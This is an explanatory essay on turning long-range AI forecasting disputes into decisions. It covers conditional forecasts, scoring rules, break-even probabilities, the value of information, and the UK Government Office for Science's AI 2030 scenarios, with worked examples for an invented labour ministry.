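# Turning long-range AI scenario debates into conditional forecasts that inform decisions

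## Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

Long-range AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do over the coming decades and how it will affect economies and societies. Researchers survey experts, extrapolate trends, run prediction markets and write scenarios of possible futures, and they reach very different answers. Governments, companies and funders have to pass laws and spend money before anyone knows which answers are right. Conditional forecasts, which are estimates of what will happen if something else happens, are one way to use these disagreements to inform decisions that have to be made now.

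Forecasts differ on how fast AI will change the economy. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect even very capable systems to spread through the economy slowly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find some historical support for each view. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across whole sectors, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

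A government deciding whether to expand its retraining programmes and unemployment insurance can't wait for the dispute to end. In a report published by the US policy research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues point out that this kind of capacity takes years of legislation and administration to build. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and people directed and checked it.) A government that starts building when the layoffs show up in the statistics will leave workers unprotected when the layoffs are at their worst. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government that builds early may tie up money for a decade or two that it could have spent on something else.

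### Three kinds of statement about the future

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, and its author may or may not give it a probability. A forecast always includes a number. In an unconditional forecast, that number reflects everything the forecaster believes about how things will turn out. In a conditional forecast, it is the probability or expected size of an outcome if a stated condition holds.

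Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used all three in one survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. An example of each:

- Scenario: by 2030, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help out in any home or factory in the world.
- Unconditional forecast: the US economy will grow by 2.5 per cent a year to 2050.
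- Conditional forecast: if that scenario comes about, the US economy will grow by 3.5 per cent a year to 2050.

The growth figures are the economists' median forecasts. An extra percentage point of growth would make the economy of 2050 about 25 per cent larger, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists were much less certain when asked to assume rapid progress, and considered growth of 1 per cent and growth of 7 per cent both plausible.

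Hardly any scenario will come true in full, though people often read one as a prediction that it will. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs one of many possible futures for this sort of reason. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by writing three scenarios, for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asking which of them the world of 2030 would resemble most. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance of being the closest match. The chance that everything in it comes true is presumably far lower.

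### Conditional probability in whole numbers

Imagine 100 futures that a forecaster considers equally likely. AI progress is rapid in 25 of them. The forecaster then asks in how many there are large job losses, and arrives at these (invented) counts:

| | Large job losses | No large job losses | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| No rapid AI progress | 3 | 72 | 75 |
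| All futures | 13 | 87 | 100 |

The probability of job losses given rapid progress depends only on the top row. Job losses happen in 10 of the 25 futures in that row, so the conditional probability is 40 per cent. Without rapid progress it is 3 in 75, or 4 per cent. The probability of rapid progress given job losses is much higher, at 10 in 13, or about 77 per cent, and it is easy to confuse the two in an argument.

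The law of total probability puts the pieces back together. Write U for the outcome in dispute, C for the condition, and a vertical bar for "given":

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

With the numbers in the table, that is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.13, which matches the 13 futures in the bottom row.

The law of total probability is useful because people's first answers often break it. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who puts a distant outcome at 10 per cent without much thought. The expert then gives a related event a 25 per cent chance, and puts the outcome at 40 per cent if the event happens and 4 per cent if it doesn't. Together, these estimates imply 13 per cent. Molly, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, takes this as a sign that the exercise has clarified the expert's view. That seems plausible,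 though the algebra doesn't guarantee that 13 per cent is closer to the truth than 10. The exercise does break the forecast into separate estimates, so someone who disagrees can identify which ones they dispute.

The same weighted average works for quantities such as growth rates, so we can roughly check whether the economists' forecasts are consistent. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent probability and the moderate one 47 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent for the slow one. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the median economist's growth forecast at 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 2.8 per cent in the moderate one. With the 3.5 per cent forecast for the rapid scenario, the weighted average is 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.8 + 0.14 × 3.5, or about 2.6 per cent. The economists gave 2.5 per cent when asked directly. The law holds exactly only for one person's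 own expectations, and these figures mix average probabilities with median growth rates, so a gap of a tenth of a point doesn't show that the forecasts are inconsistent.

### Checking forecasts against events

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast has come true, and nobody can check a forecast without them. "AI will cause mass unemployment" has none, while "The official US labour force participation rate for 2030 will be below 60 per cent" comes close if the author also names the statistical series and the date on which to read it.

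The wording of a forecasting question can affect the answer more than the evidence does. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labour only by 2116, though the two events seem nearly the same. Wording also affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Prediction markets need a definition of AGI that a judge can verify. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the resulting narrower definition makes the markets' dates too early for anyone who has a broader idea in mind.

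Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, explain what goes wrong when people skip this step. "Might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance, depending on context. And a pundit whose prediction fails can reply that it almost came true or eventually will.

One test of forecasts, once events resolve, is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she uses. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone in a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days could forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet.

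The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing wet days from dry ones. The score for each question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all her questions. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70 per cent but announces 90 per cent can expect a score of 0.25, compared with 0.21 if she had announced 70 per cent.

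The score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which is a weakness for AI catastrophes because most forecasters consider them improbable. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001, which are practically identical even though the first forecaster thought the event ten times as likely.

A forecasting tournament is a competition in which many people, teams or algorithms answer the same questions and the organisers score them afterwards. Most later tournaments follow the model of one that began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programmes compete to put probabilities on more than 200 questions. The subjects included the oil price, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Tetlock and colleagues ran the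 winning programme, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they put the most accurate 2 per cent of their forecasters together in elite teams. These were the first superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in tournaments. They did not soon fall back to average accuracy, although some experts had warned that the lucky ones would. The Forecasting Research Institute now also gives the title to people who have done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

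That record comes from questions that resolved during the tournament. Nobody has a record on AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has resolved. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

### Why some planners leave the numbers off

A sizeable group of planners would rather not use probabilities at all in a dispute like this one, which they call a case of deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces at work relate to one another, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and the AI dispute seems to involve all three. Molly ranks emerging technologies lowest in predictability, below elections and economic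 indicators, because experts disagree about what causes what as well as about the odds.

Planners objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios before the AI debate began. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) traces the objection to the first generation of scenario planners, who worked at the oil company Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN. Most of their successors have also rejected probabilities, though Millett considers the question far from settled. Shell's planners reasonably argued that probabilities for a set of scenarios make sense only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. A set of scenarios spanning several decades will miss much of what could happen because nobody has thought of it.

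Another worry is that planners who hear that one future is the likeliest will be tempted to prepare for that one alone. Sarma and colleagues warn against fixing plans on futures that seem comfortable and probable. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Lempert (2025) goes further in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that under deep uncertainty, expert advice given as predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

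Forecasters answer that planners still make a judgement when they leave off the number. A ministry that spends ten times as much on one scenario as on another has made some estimate of how much each deserves, and without numbers nobody can examine that estimate or learn from its failure. Tetlock and colleagues add that keeping score puts pressure on the losing side to think again, especially if it keeps losing. In the journal *Foresight*, Tetlock and Peter Scoblic (2021) proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts, since each has its own strengths. Several commentators the journal invited to reply were doubtful. They distinguished risk, which one can quantify, from uncertainty, which perhaps one can't.

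The planners' case against assigning probabilities is much stronger for whole scenarios than for particular events within them. Whatever surprises the next few years bring, the labour force participation rate for 2030 will be below 60 per cent or it won't, and those two possibilities do cover everything. A planner can therefore refuse to say how likely the rapid scenario is and still want a good forecast of the developments that would show whether the world is heading towards it. The disagreement is harder to resolve for outcomes in 2050, because forecasters can give a number but nobody will be able to score it for a long time.

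### What a bare probability leaves out

Suppose the forecasters win the argument, and a minister learns that there is a 20 per cent chance of a steep fall in employment by 2035. The minister would still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues use the same figure to state this central problem, which they think is part of the reason decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts.

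Under the law of total probability, a forecast of 20 per cent is consistent with two different situations. The chance may be 20 per cent whether or not the government expands retraining. Or it may be 10 per cent with the expansion and 25 per cent without it, if the forecaster thinks the expansion has a one-in-three chance of going ahead, since ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 25 = 20. The minister has a strong reason to pay for the expansion in the second case, but would need some other reason in the first. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how the path of AI would differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic efforts.

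This is slightly too strong for some choices. An umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but knowing that the chance is 20 per cent still helps someone decide whether to carry one. Similarly, unemployment insurance may not prevent any layoffs, but it may greatly help the people who lose their jobs. Even here, the minister also needs to know how bad the losses would be with and without the insurance.

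Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast the effect of each of six policies separately. Economists expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point if AI progress is rapid, which the Forecasting Research Institute translates into some 2.76 million more people in the labour force. They gave the programme only a 10 per cent chance of adoption. The estimate of its effect is a causal forecast, which predicts what would happen if someone brought about the condition and changed nothing else. An ordinary conditional forecast could have made the programme look harmful even if it helps. Governments tend to expand retraining when layoffs are already under way, so a forecaster might reasonably expect lower employment in the futures where the programme passes.

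Turning a dispute into a decision takes several steps. The decision-maker sets out the options and the deadline, and asks whether the dispute could change which option is best. Planners write scenarios that test the options. The two sides look for their crux, a point that would change at least one side's view if settled. They also look for indicator questions, which resolve soon and bear on the distant outcome. Forecasters answer these questions, conditionally where that helps, and check that their answers are consistent. Analysts separate what a policy would cause from what its adoption would only be evidence of, and weight each forecast by the forecasters' track records. The decision-maker then chooses a plan and decides in advance which observable events or forecast levels will trigger a review or action.

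## Starting from the decision and testing whether the dispute matters to it

A decision often requires a much less precise answer than the one the two sides are arguing about. A ministry that may fund a programme this year needs to know whether rapid AI progress is likely enough to justify the cost. The two sides may agree that it is, even if one thinks rapid progress three times as likely as the other does, so it makes sense to check for this before paying for any forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that policymakers insist on being told what to do now, and suggests working out how timely and accurate a forecast has to be to inform a choice before it is too late.

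### Writing the decision down

Take an invented labour ministry that is considering a new system for paying and retraining laid-off workers. Before anyone mentions a probability, its staff write down five things:

- Decision-maker: the minister, who controls this ministry's budget and no other.
- Options: build the system now, build nothing, or wait a year and choose then.
- Date: the budget closes in March.
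- Outcomes that matter: how much the government spends over the next ten years.
- What the ministry can reverse: very little, since it can't get the money back after building.

"Prepare for advanced AI" doesn't count as an option, because nobody can say what it costs. A forecasting question that resolves in two years can't help a minister who must choose in March, unless the minister can wait. The answers are also specific to one decision-maker. Sarma and colleagues point out that the head of an AI company and a research funder may face different limits on how fast they can act, so the same forecast can be useful to one and too late for the other.

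### The break-even probability

Suppose the system costs $40 million. If AI progress is rapid, it saves the government $300 million in emergency payments, and otherwise it saves nothing. Write p for the probability of rapid progress. The expected saving is p × 300, so the system is worth building if

p × 300 > 40, which means p > 40 / 300, or about 13 per cent.

The break-even probability is the probability at which building and not building are equally good. If the measure helps only when the outcome occurs, the break-even probability is the measure's cost divided by its benefit in that case.

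The average economist in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. Someone impressed by *AI 2027* might say 50 per cent. Both numbers are above the break-even probability of 13 per cent, so both people should want the system built, and the minister doesn't need to find out who is right. If the system costs $90 million, the break-even probability rises to 30 per cent. The economist would then expect to lose $48 million by building it and the other person would expect to gain $60 million, so their dispute matters to the minister's decision.

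The economist's 14 per cent is only just above the threshold at the lower price, and a $2 million cost overrun would eliminate that margin. In a case like that, a better cost estimate from the builders may be as useful as a better forecast of AI.

Most real measures are more complicated, but the calculation is easy to adapt. If the $90 million system would also save $30 million without rapid progress, the ministry is paying $60 million for a chance at an extra $270 million, and the break-even probability is 22 per cent. Or suppose the system saves nothing without rapid progress, and there is a one-in-three chance that rapid progress comes before it is ready. The expected saving under rapid progress then falls to $200 million, and the break-even probability is 45 per cent. So someone who expects rapid progress very soon may have less reason to build than someone who expects it a little later.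 Sarma and colleagues similarly note that if AGI is one to four years away, there would be little time for much of the preparation they recommend.

Officials already use this method outside AI. The *Uncertainty Analysis Draft White Paper* from the US Department of Health and Human Services lists break-even analysis first among its tools.

### What it is worth to find out first

If the minister thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress, the expected saving from the $90 million system is $75 million. This is less than the cost, so the ministry does not build it.

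Now imagine that someone could tell the minister for certain, before March, whether progress will be rapid. In 25 of 100 equally likely futures the answer is yes, and the ministry builds and comes out $210 million ahead. In the other 75 it builds nothing and loses nothing. Averaged over all 100 futures, the gain is 0.25 × 210, or $52.5 million. This is the decision value of perfect information, and it is the most the ministry should pay for any forecast of AI progress, however good. (Informativeness, which a later section covers, measures how far an answer would shift a belief, whether or not any choice depends on it.)

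Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose the ministry can watch for an early signal, such as a jump in layoffs in the few occupations that adopt AI first. Suppose also that the signal would appear in 80 per cent of rapid futures and 20 per cent of the others. It would then appear in 20 of the 25 rapid futures and 15 of the other 75. If the ministry sees the signal, the probability of rapid progress is 20 in 35, or 57 per cent, and it should build. If it doesn't, the probability is 5 in 65, or about 8 per cent, and it shouldn't build.

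So the ministry builds in 35 of the 100 futures. It spends 35 × $90 million = $3,150 million and saves 20 × $300 million = $6,000 million. The net saving is $2,850 million, or an average of $28.5 million per future, which makes the imperfect signal worth a little over half as much as certainty.

A signal is worth nothing to a decision-maker who would do the same thing whether or not it appeared. In the case of the $40 million system, the person who says 50 per cent would still say 20 per cent if the signal failed to appear. That is above the break-even probability of 13 per cent, so the signal has no value to that person. The economist who says 14 per cent would drop to about 4 per cent and cancel the project, and so should be willing to pay about $20 million for the signal. Both should go ahead with the project if they have to choose today, but they may still disagree about whether to wait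 for the signal.

All these figures assume that waiting costs nothing, which is unlikely. If the ministry waits for the signal, some workers will lose their jobs before the system is ready, and it will save less than $300 million. The table shows what waiting for the signal gains over the best choice available now, in millions of dollars, for the $90 million system:

| Saving lost by waiting | Gain from waiting if p is 25 per cent | Gain from waiting if p is 50 per cent |
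|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5 | 15 |
| 25 | 23.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 18.5 | −5 |
| 100 | 8.5 | −25 |

At a probability of 25 per cent, the alternative to waiting is to build nothing, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the ministry loses no more than $142.5 million of the saving. At 50 per cent, the alternative is to build at once, and the limit falls to $37.5 million. People who disagree about the probability will therefore often disagree about how long to wait, even if they agree about what the signal would mean.

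The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but delay can also do harm.

A trial is sometimes a useful alternative to committing fully or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm choosing among full AI deployment now, a limited pilot, and waiting. Faster progress can make full deployment now less attractive, because a system installed today may capture only a small share of later improvements. A pilot can still be worthwhile if the firm learns enough about its own organisation. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the result comes from a theoretical model, but the same reasoning applies to the ministry. A trial with a few thousand workers would test whether the system saves $300 million. It would provide little evidence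 about whether AI progress will be rapid, so it helps only if the main doubt is about the savings.

A trial is less safe when nobody can undo what it starts. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that a company can scale up but never scale back. Scaling up reveals the technology's dangers but may lock them in. The company can also learn something by waiting, though this delays the benefits. The paper shows that when a regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's, the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

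### Acting too early and acting too late

Many people argue that governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon, because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against this view. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have technical staff and the means to test AI systems, which are useful anyway.

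But early preparation also ties up money, and premature regulation can favour large companies over startups, obstruct open-source development and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument from unequal harms, taken far enough, would justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

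The break-even probability can take account of both mistakes. If the ministry builds the $90 million system and progress is slow, it has wasted $90 million. If it doesn't build and progress is rapid, it has missed a net gain of $210 million. Then:

break-even probability = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

This is 90 / (90 + 210), or 30 per cent as before. If failing to act costs ten times as much as acting needlessly, the break-even probability falls to one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, but acting is still not justified below that. Someone who worries about the hidden costs of regulation can add an estimate of them to the cost of acting needlessly and see how far the break-even probability rises. Being able to reverse the decision lowers it. If the ministry could recover $50 million by selling the system after slow progress, acting needlessly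 would cost only $40 million, and the break-even probability would fall from 30 to 16 per cent.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much the case for them depends on when transformative AI arrives:

| Policy | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, forums for international coordination | Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different kind of technology |
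| Support for research, computing infrastructure and training of specialists | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Aggressive safety requirements in the near term | If timelines are short |
| A wait-and-see approach to the workforce | If timelines are long |

They want governments to say openly when a policy rests on an assumption about timing, and to reconsider it as evidence comes in. The sorting is useful, but a policy in the top row isn't necessarily worth its cost. A testing laboratory that helps a little in every future may still cost more than its benefits are worth in most of them. The dispute over timelines is irrelevant to the decision only if the policy's break-even probability is lower than every probability a serious participant would defend.

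Sarma and colleagues also think that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government that meets a dangerous capability unprepared loses far more than one that builds its testing capacity too soon. This argument is persuasive for testing capacity, which is fairly cheap, but weaker for strict rules on what companies may release, which would do much more harm if they proved unnecessary.

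The capacity to pay extra benefits takes years to build, so their advice on jobs separates the decision to build it from the decision to pay. The dispute about AI progress bears mainly on whether to build, because the government can look at employment figures when it decides whether to pay.

### People who agree on the odds and still disagree

One objection is that much of the AI dispute may be about values, in which case better forecasts won't settle it. Sarma and colleagues accept that two people with identical forecasts may choose differently. For instance, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

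*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction. (Jones stresses that the risk figure is made up.) If each doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, however rich they already are, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction. Under another standard assumption in economics, there is a limit to how good extra consumption can make a life. With the same forecasts of growth and risk, it is then best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk.

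Forecasts of the yearly risk still matter in this example. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption, so running the AI is worthwhile at the outset only if the yearly risk is below 10 / 6, or about 1.7 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, it is best never to start, whichever assumption about wellbeing is right. The two camps disagree only when the risk is below the threshold, and then only about when to stop.

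A choice about whose interests to count can have an even larger effect. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If better medicine would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33 per cent. Someone who also cares about future generations would presumably accept far less risk. Bostrom deliberately leaves those generations out. His fuller models, in which safety improves over time, often recommend waiting a few years if the initial risk is high. Even so, Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats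 the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

The best reply to the objection is to calculate a break-even probability for each party from that party's own values. Suppose the minister counts only the government's money and needs a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress before spending $90 million. A colleague thinks that sparing workers the hardship is worth another $200 million, and so needs only an 18 per cent chance. If they both believe the chance is 25 per cent, they disagree only because of their values, and arguing about AI progress would waste their time. But a forecast that moved them both below 18 per cent or above 30 would lead them to the same choice without either changing their values. If no believable forecast could do that, the question is political, and someone has to decide whose values count.

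### Very small probabilities of very large losses

The other serious objection is that a large enough potential loss can outweigh every other consideration. If the $90 million system might avert a $300 trillion loss, its break-even probability would be about 1 in 3.3 million. Hardly anyone could confidently put the chance lower than that, so the ministry would have to build the system, along with every other project whose supporters could describe a comparable disaster. A critic could just as easily describe a tiny chance that the project itself causes the disaster, and the decision would then depend on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can check.

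Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better Brier score. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare risks can therefore go undetected indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI existential risk, since a state that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons they could be expected to accept.

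Defenders answer that the probabilities in the AI debate are usually much larger than those in Pascal's wager, where a minute chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, or even a few orders of magnitude lower, are too large to be Pascalian, but suggests that 1 in 10 billion might be small enough.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show how much government spending on prevention one can justify without appealing to astronomical stakes. They agree that counting every possible future person would justify too much, because governments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. So they use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with the value that US agencies place on reducing people's risk of death.

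Their proposed US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even for people who place no value on future generations.

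The programme would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 6 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. That figure is a judgement, and it won't convince anyone who distrusts all such estimates. But the dispute is now about whether a particular set of measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 6 in 10,000, which is much easier to argue about than the value of the whole future.

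Whether the dispute over AI extinction matters to a budget can depend on how much spending reduces the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a 1 per cent risk over the next decade and finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it, ignoring future generations. This baseline case assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that. Setting spending to zero in the paper's formula gives a break-even risk of about 0.24 per cent for the decade, below which it is best to spend nothing.

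The median forecasts from a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss fall on either side of this break-even risk. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, that is roughly 0.4 and 0.05 per cent a decade, so the experts should want to spend something and the superforecasters nothing. But if spending could remove all the risk, and a year's GDP would remove 90 per cent of it, the break-even risk falls to about 0.04 per cent and both groups should pay. An official setting this budget might therefore learn more from studying which safety measures work than from further argument about the probability of extinction.

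The objection still applies when the break-even probability is so low that no evidence could show whether the true probability is above or below it. Decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes of this kind, according to Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). A decision-maker can still compare how badly each option could turn out across a range of futures without knowing how likely each future is.

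## Building scenarios that test a decision

The labour ministry's calculations took as given both its options and the $300 million the system would save if AI progress is rapid. Scenarios can check both. An official who works through how the system would operate in a particular future may find that half of it would fail there, or think of an option nobody had proposed.

The standard procedure starts with critical uncertainties, which are very important factors that nobody can predict with much confidence. Planners define a range for each one, combine the ends of the ranges, and discard the combinations that don't make sense. They keep a few that differ sharply and write each out as a story. Then they ask how every option would turn out in each story.

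### The UK government's AI scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and departments, has twice built scenarios for AI in 2030. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the first set, which a team wrote in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations.

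Next they compared each outcome with every other, looking for pairs that couldn't plausibly occur together. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. More than 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed.

Working with pairs keeps the task manageable. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so planners have only 40 combinations to consider. But a single judgement can rule out many scenarios. If planners decide that very capable AI can't coexist with low use, for instance, they eliminate 8 of the 32 possible scenarios, including every one in which habits and institutions limit the use of a powerful technology.

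For the June 2026 update, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The new scenarios follow three paths for AI capability, on which progress slows, continues or takes off:

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few job losses, minimal extra growth |
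| Open Frontier | The same, with freely available models close to the best | Considerable job losses, modest extra growth |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Some job losses, many new roles, a boom |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread job losses, with profits going mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid growth, with unemployment above recession levels |

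The sixth uncertainty is very useful to a labour ministry. AI is about equally capable in Augmented Growth, where people stay involved in most tasks, and Transformation Economy, where large numbers of people lose their jobs. An official who knew only how fast AI would progress couldn't tell which scenario to expect, so the ministry would do better to calculate its break-even probability for large job losses than for rapid AI progress.

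None of the new set's five scenarios combines very capable AI with slow adoption, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*. The 2023 set came closer with "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. GO-Science has since merged that scenario into Take-Off, where adoption scores 4, though it acknowledges that high capability and low adoption could go together and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A minister who tests a retraining system against only these five scenarios will not test it against the future that one side of the dispute considers most likely.

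### What the design choices gain and lose

In 2023 GO-Science left out any mostly benign scenario because difficult futures put more strain on a policy and most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. As a result, no scenario scored above 3 out of 5 for international cooperation, so departments couldn't see how a policy would do if countries worked together well. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

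Both sets assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI. If a scenario already included a retraining programme, the ministry couldn't use it to compare outcomes with and without the programme. This assumption makes the scenarios less realistic, and GO-Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Anyone who reads them as forecasts will probably be too pessimistic.

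The assumption applies only to the UK. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the most advanced systems, and China has nationalised its AI industry. The scenario fixes these governments' actions, so it can't show how they would respond to a British policy. This is a serious limitation when testing a proposed treaty, though it hardly affects a test of retraining policy.

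GO-Science attached no likelihoods to its 2026 scenarios, so departments that disagree about how fast AI will progress can use the same set. But GO-Science still had to judge which outcomes were plausible enough to mark the ends of each range, and users of the scenarios have to decide which ones to spend time on.

The one detailed case study in the update covers the Department of Health and Social Care, which assumed high AI capability and used only three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Staff extended each scenario further into the future and compared the effects on hospitals, social care, patients, the workforce and equity. They also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector to find out whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

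The department reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the strategic question was how the UK would deploy and benefit from it. Dropping the two slow scenarios had much the same effect as giving them a probability of zero. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in health care, and a fall in the AI market temporarily slows the economy. A department that drops this scenario won't learn how its plans would cope with that opposition or slowdown.

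GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies. The health case study doesn't name a policy that changed as a result, so it is hard to tell how much difference the scenarios made.

Scenarios can also go out of date quickly. Part of GO-Science's slowest path to 2030 seems to have come true within five months. On that path, AI systems in 2030 complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. GO-Science cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that the best models in February 2026 could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours, which is more than three working days.

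### Running a policy through the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the second exercise, they introduce a shock, such as the failure of a safety policy that everyone expected to work. The third, stress-testing, suits a ministry that already has options to compare. For each scenario, officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they could change now to make the policy hold up better.

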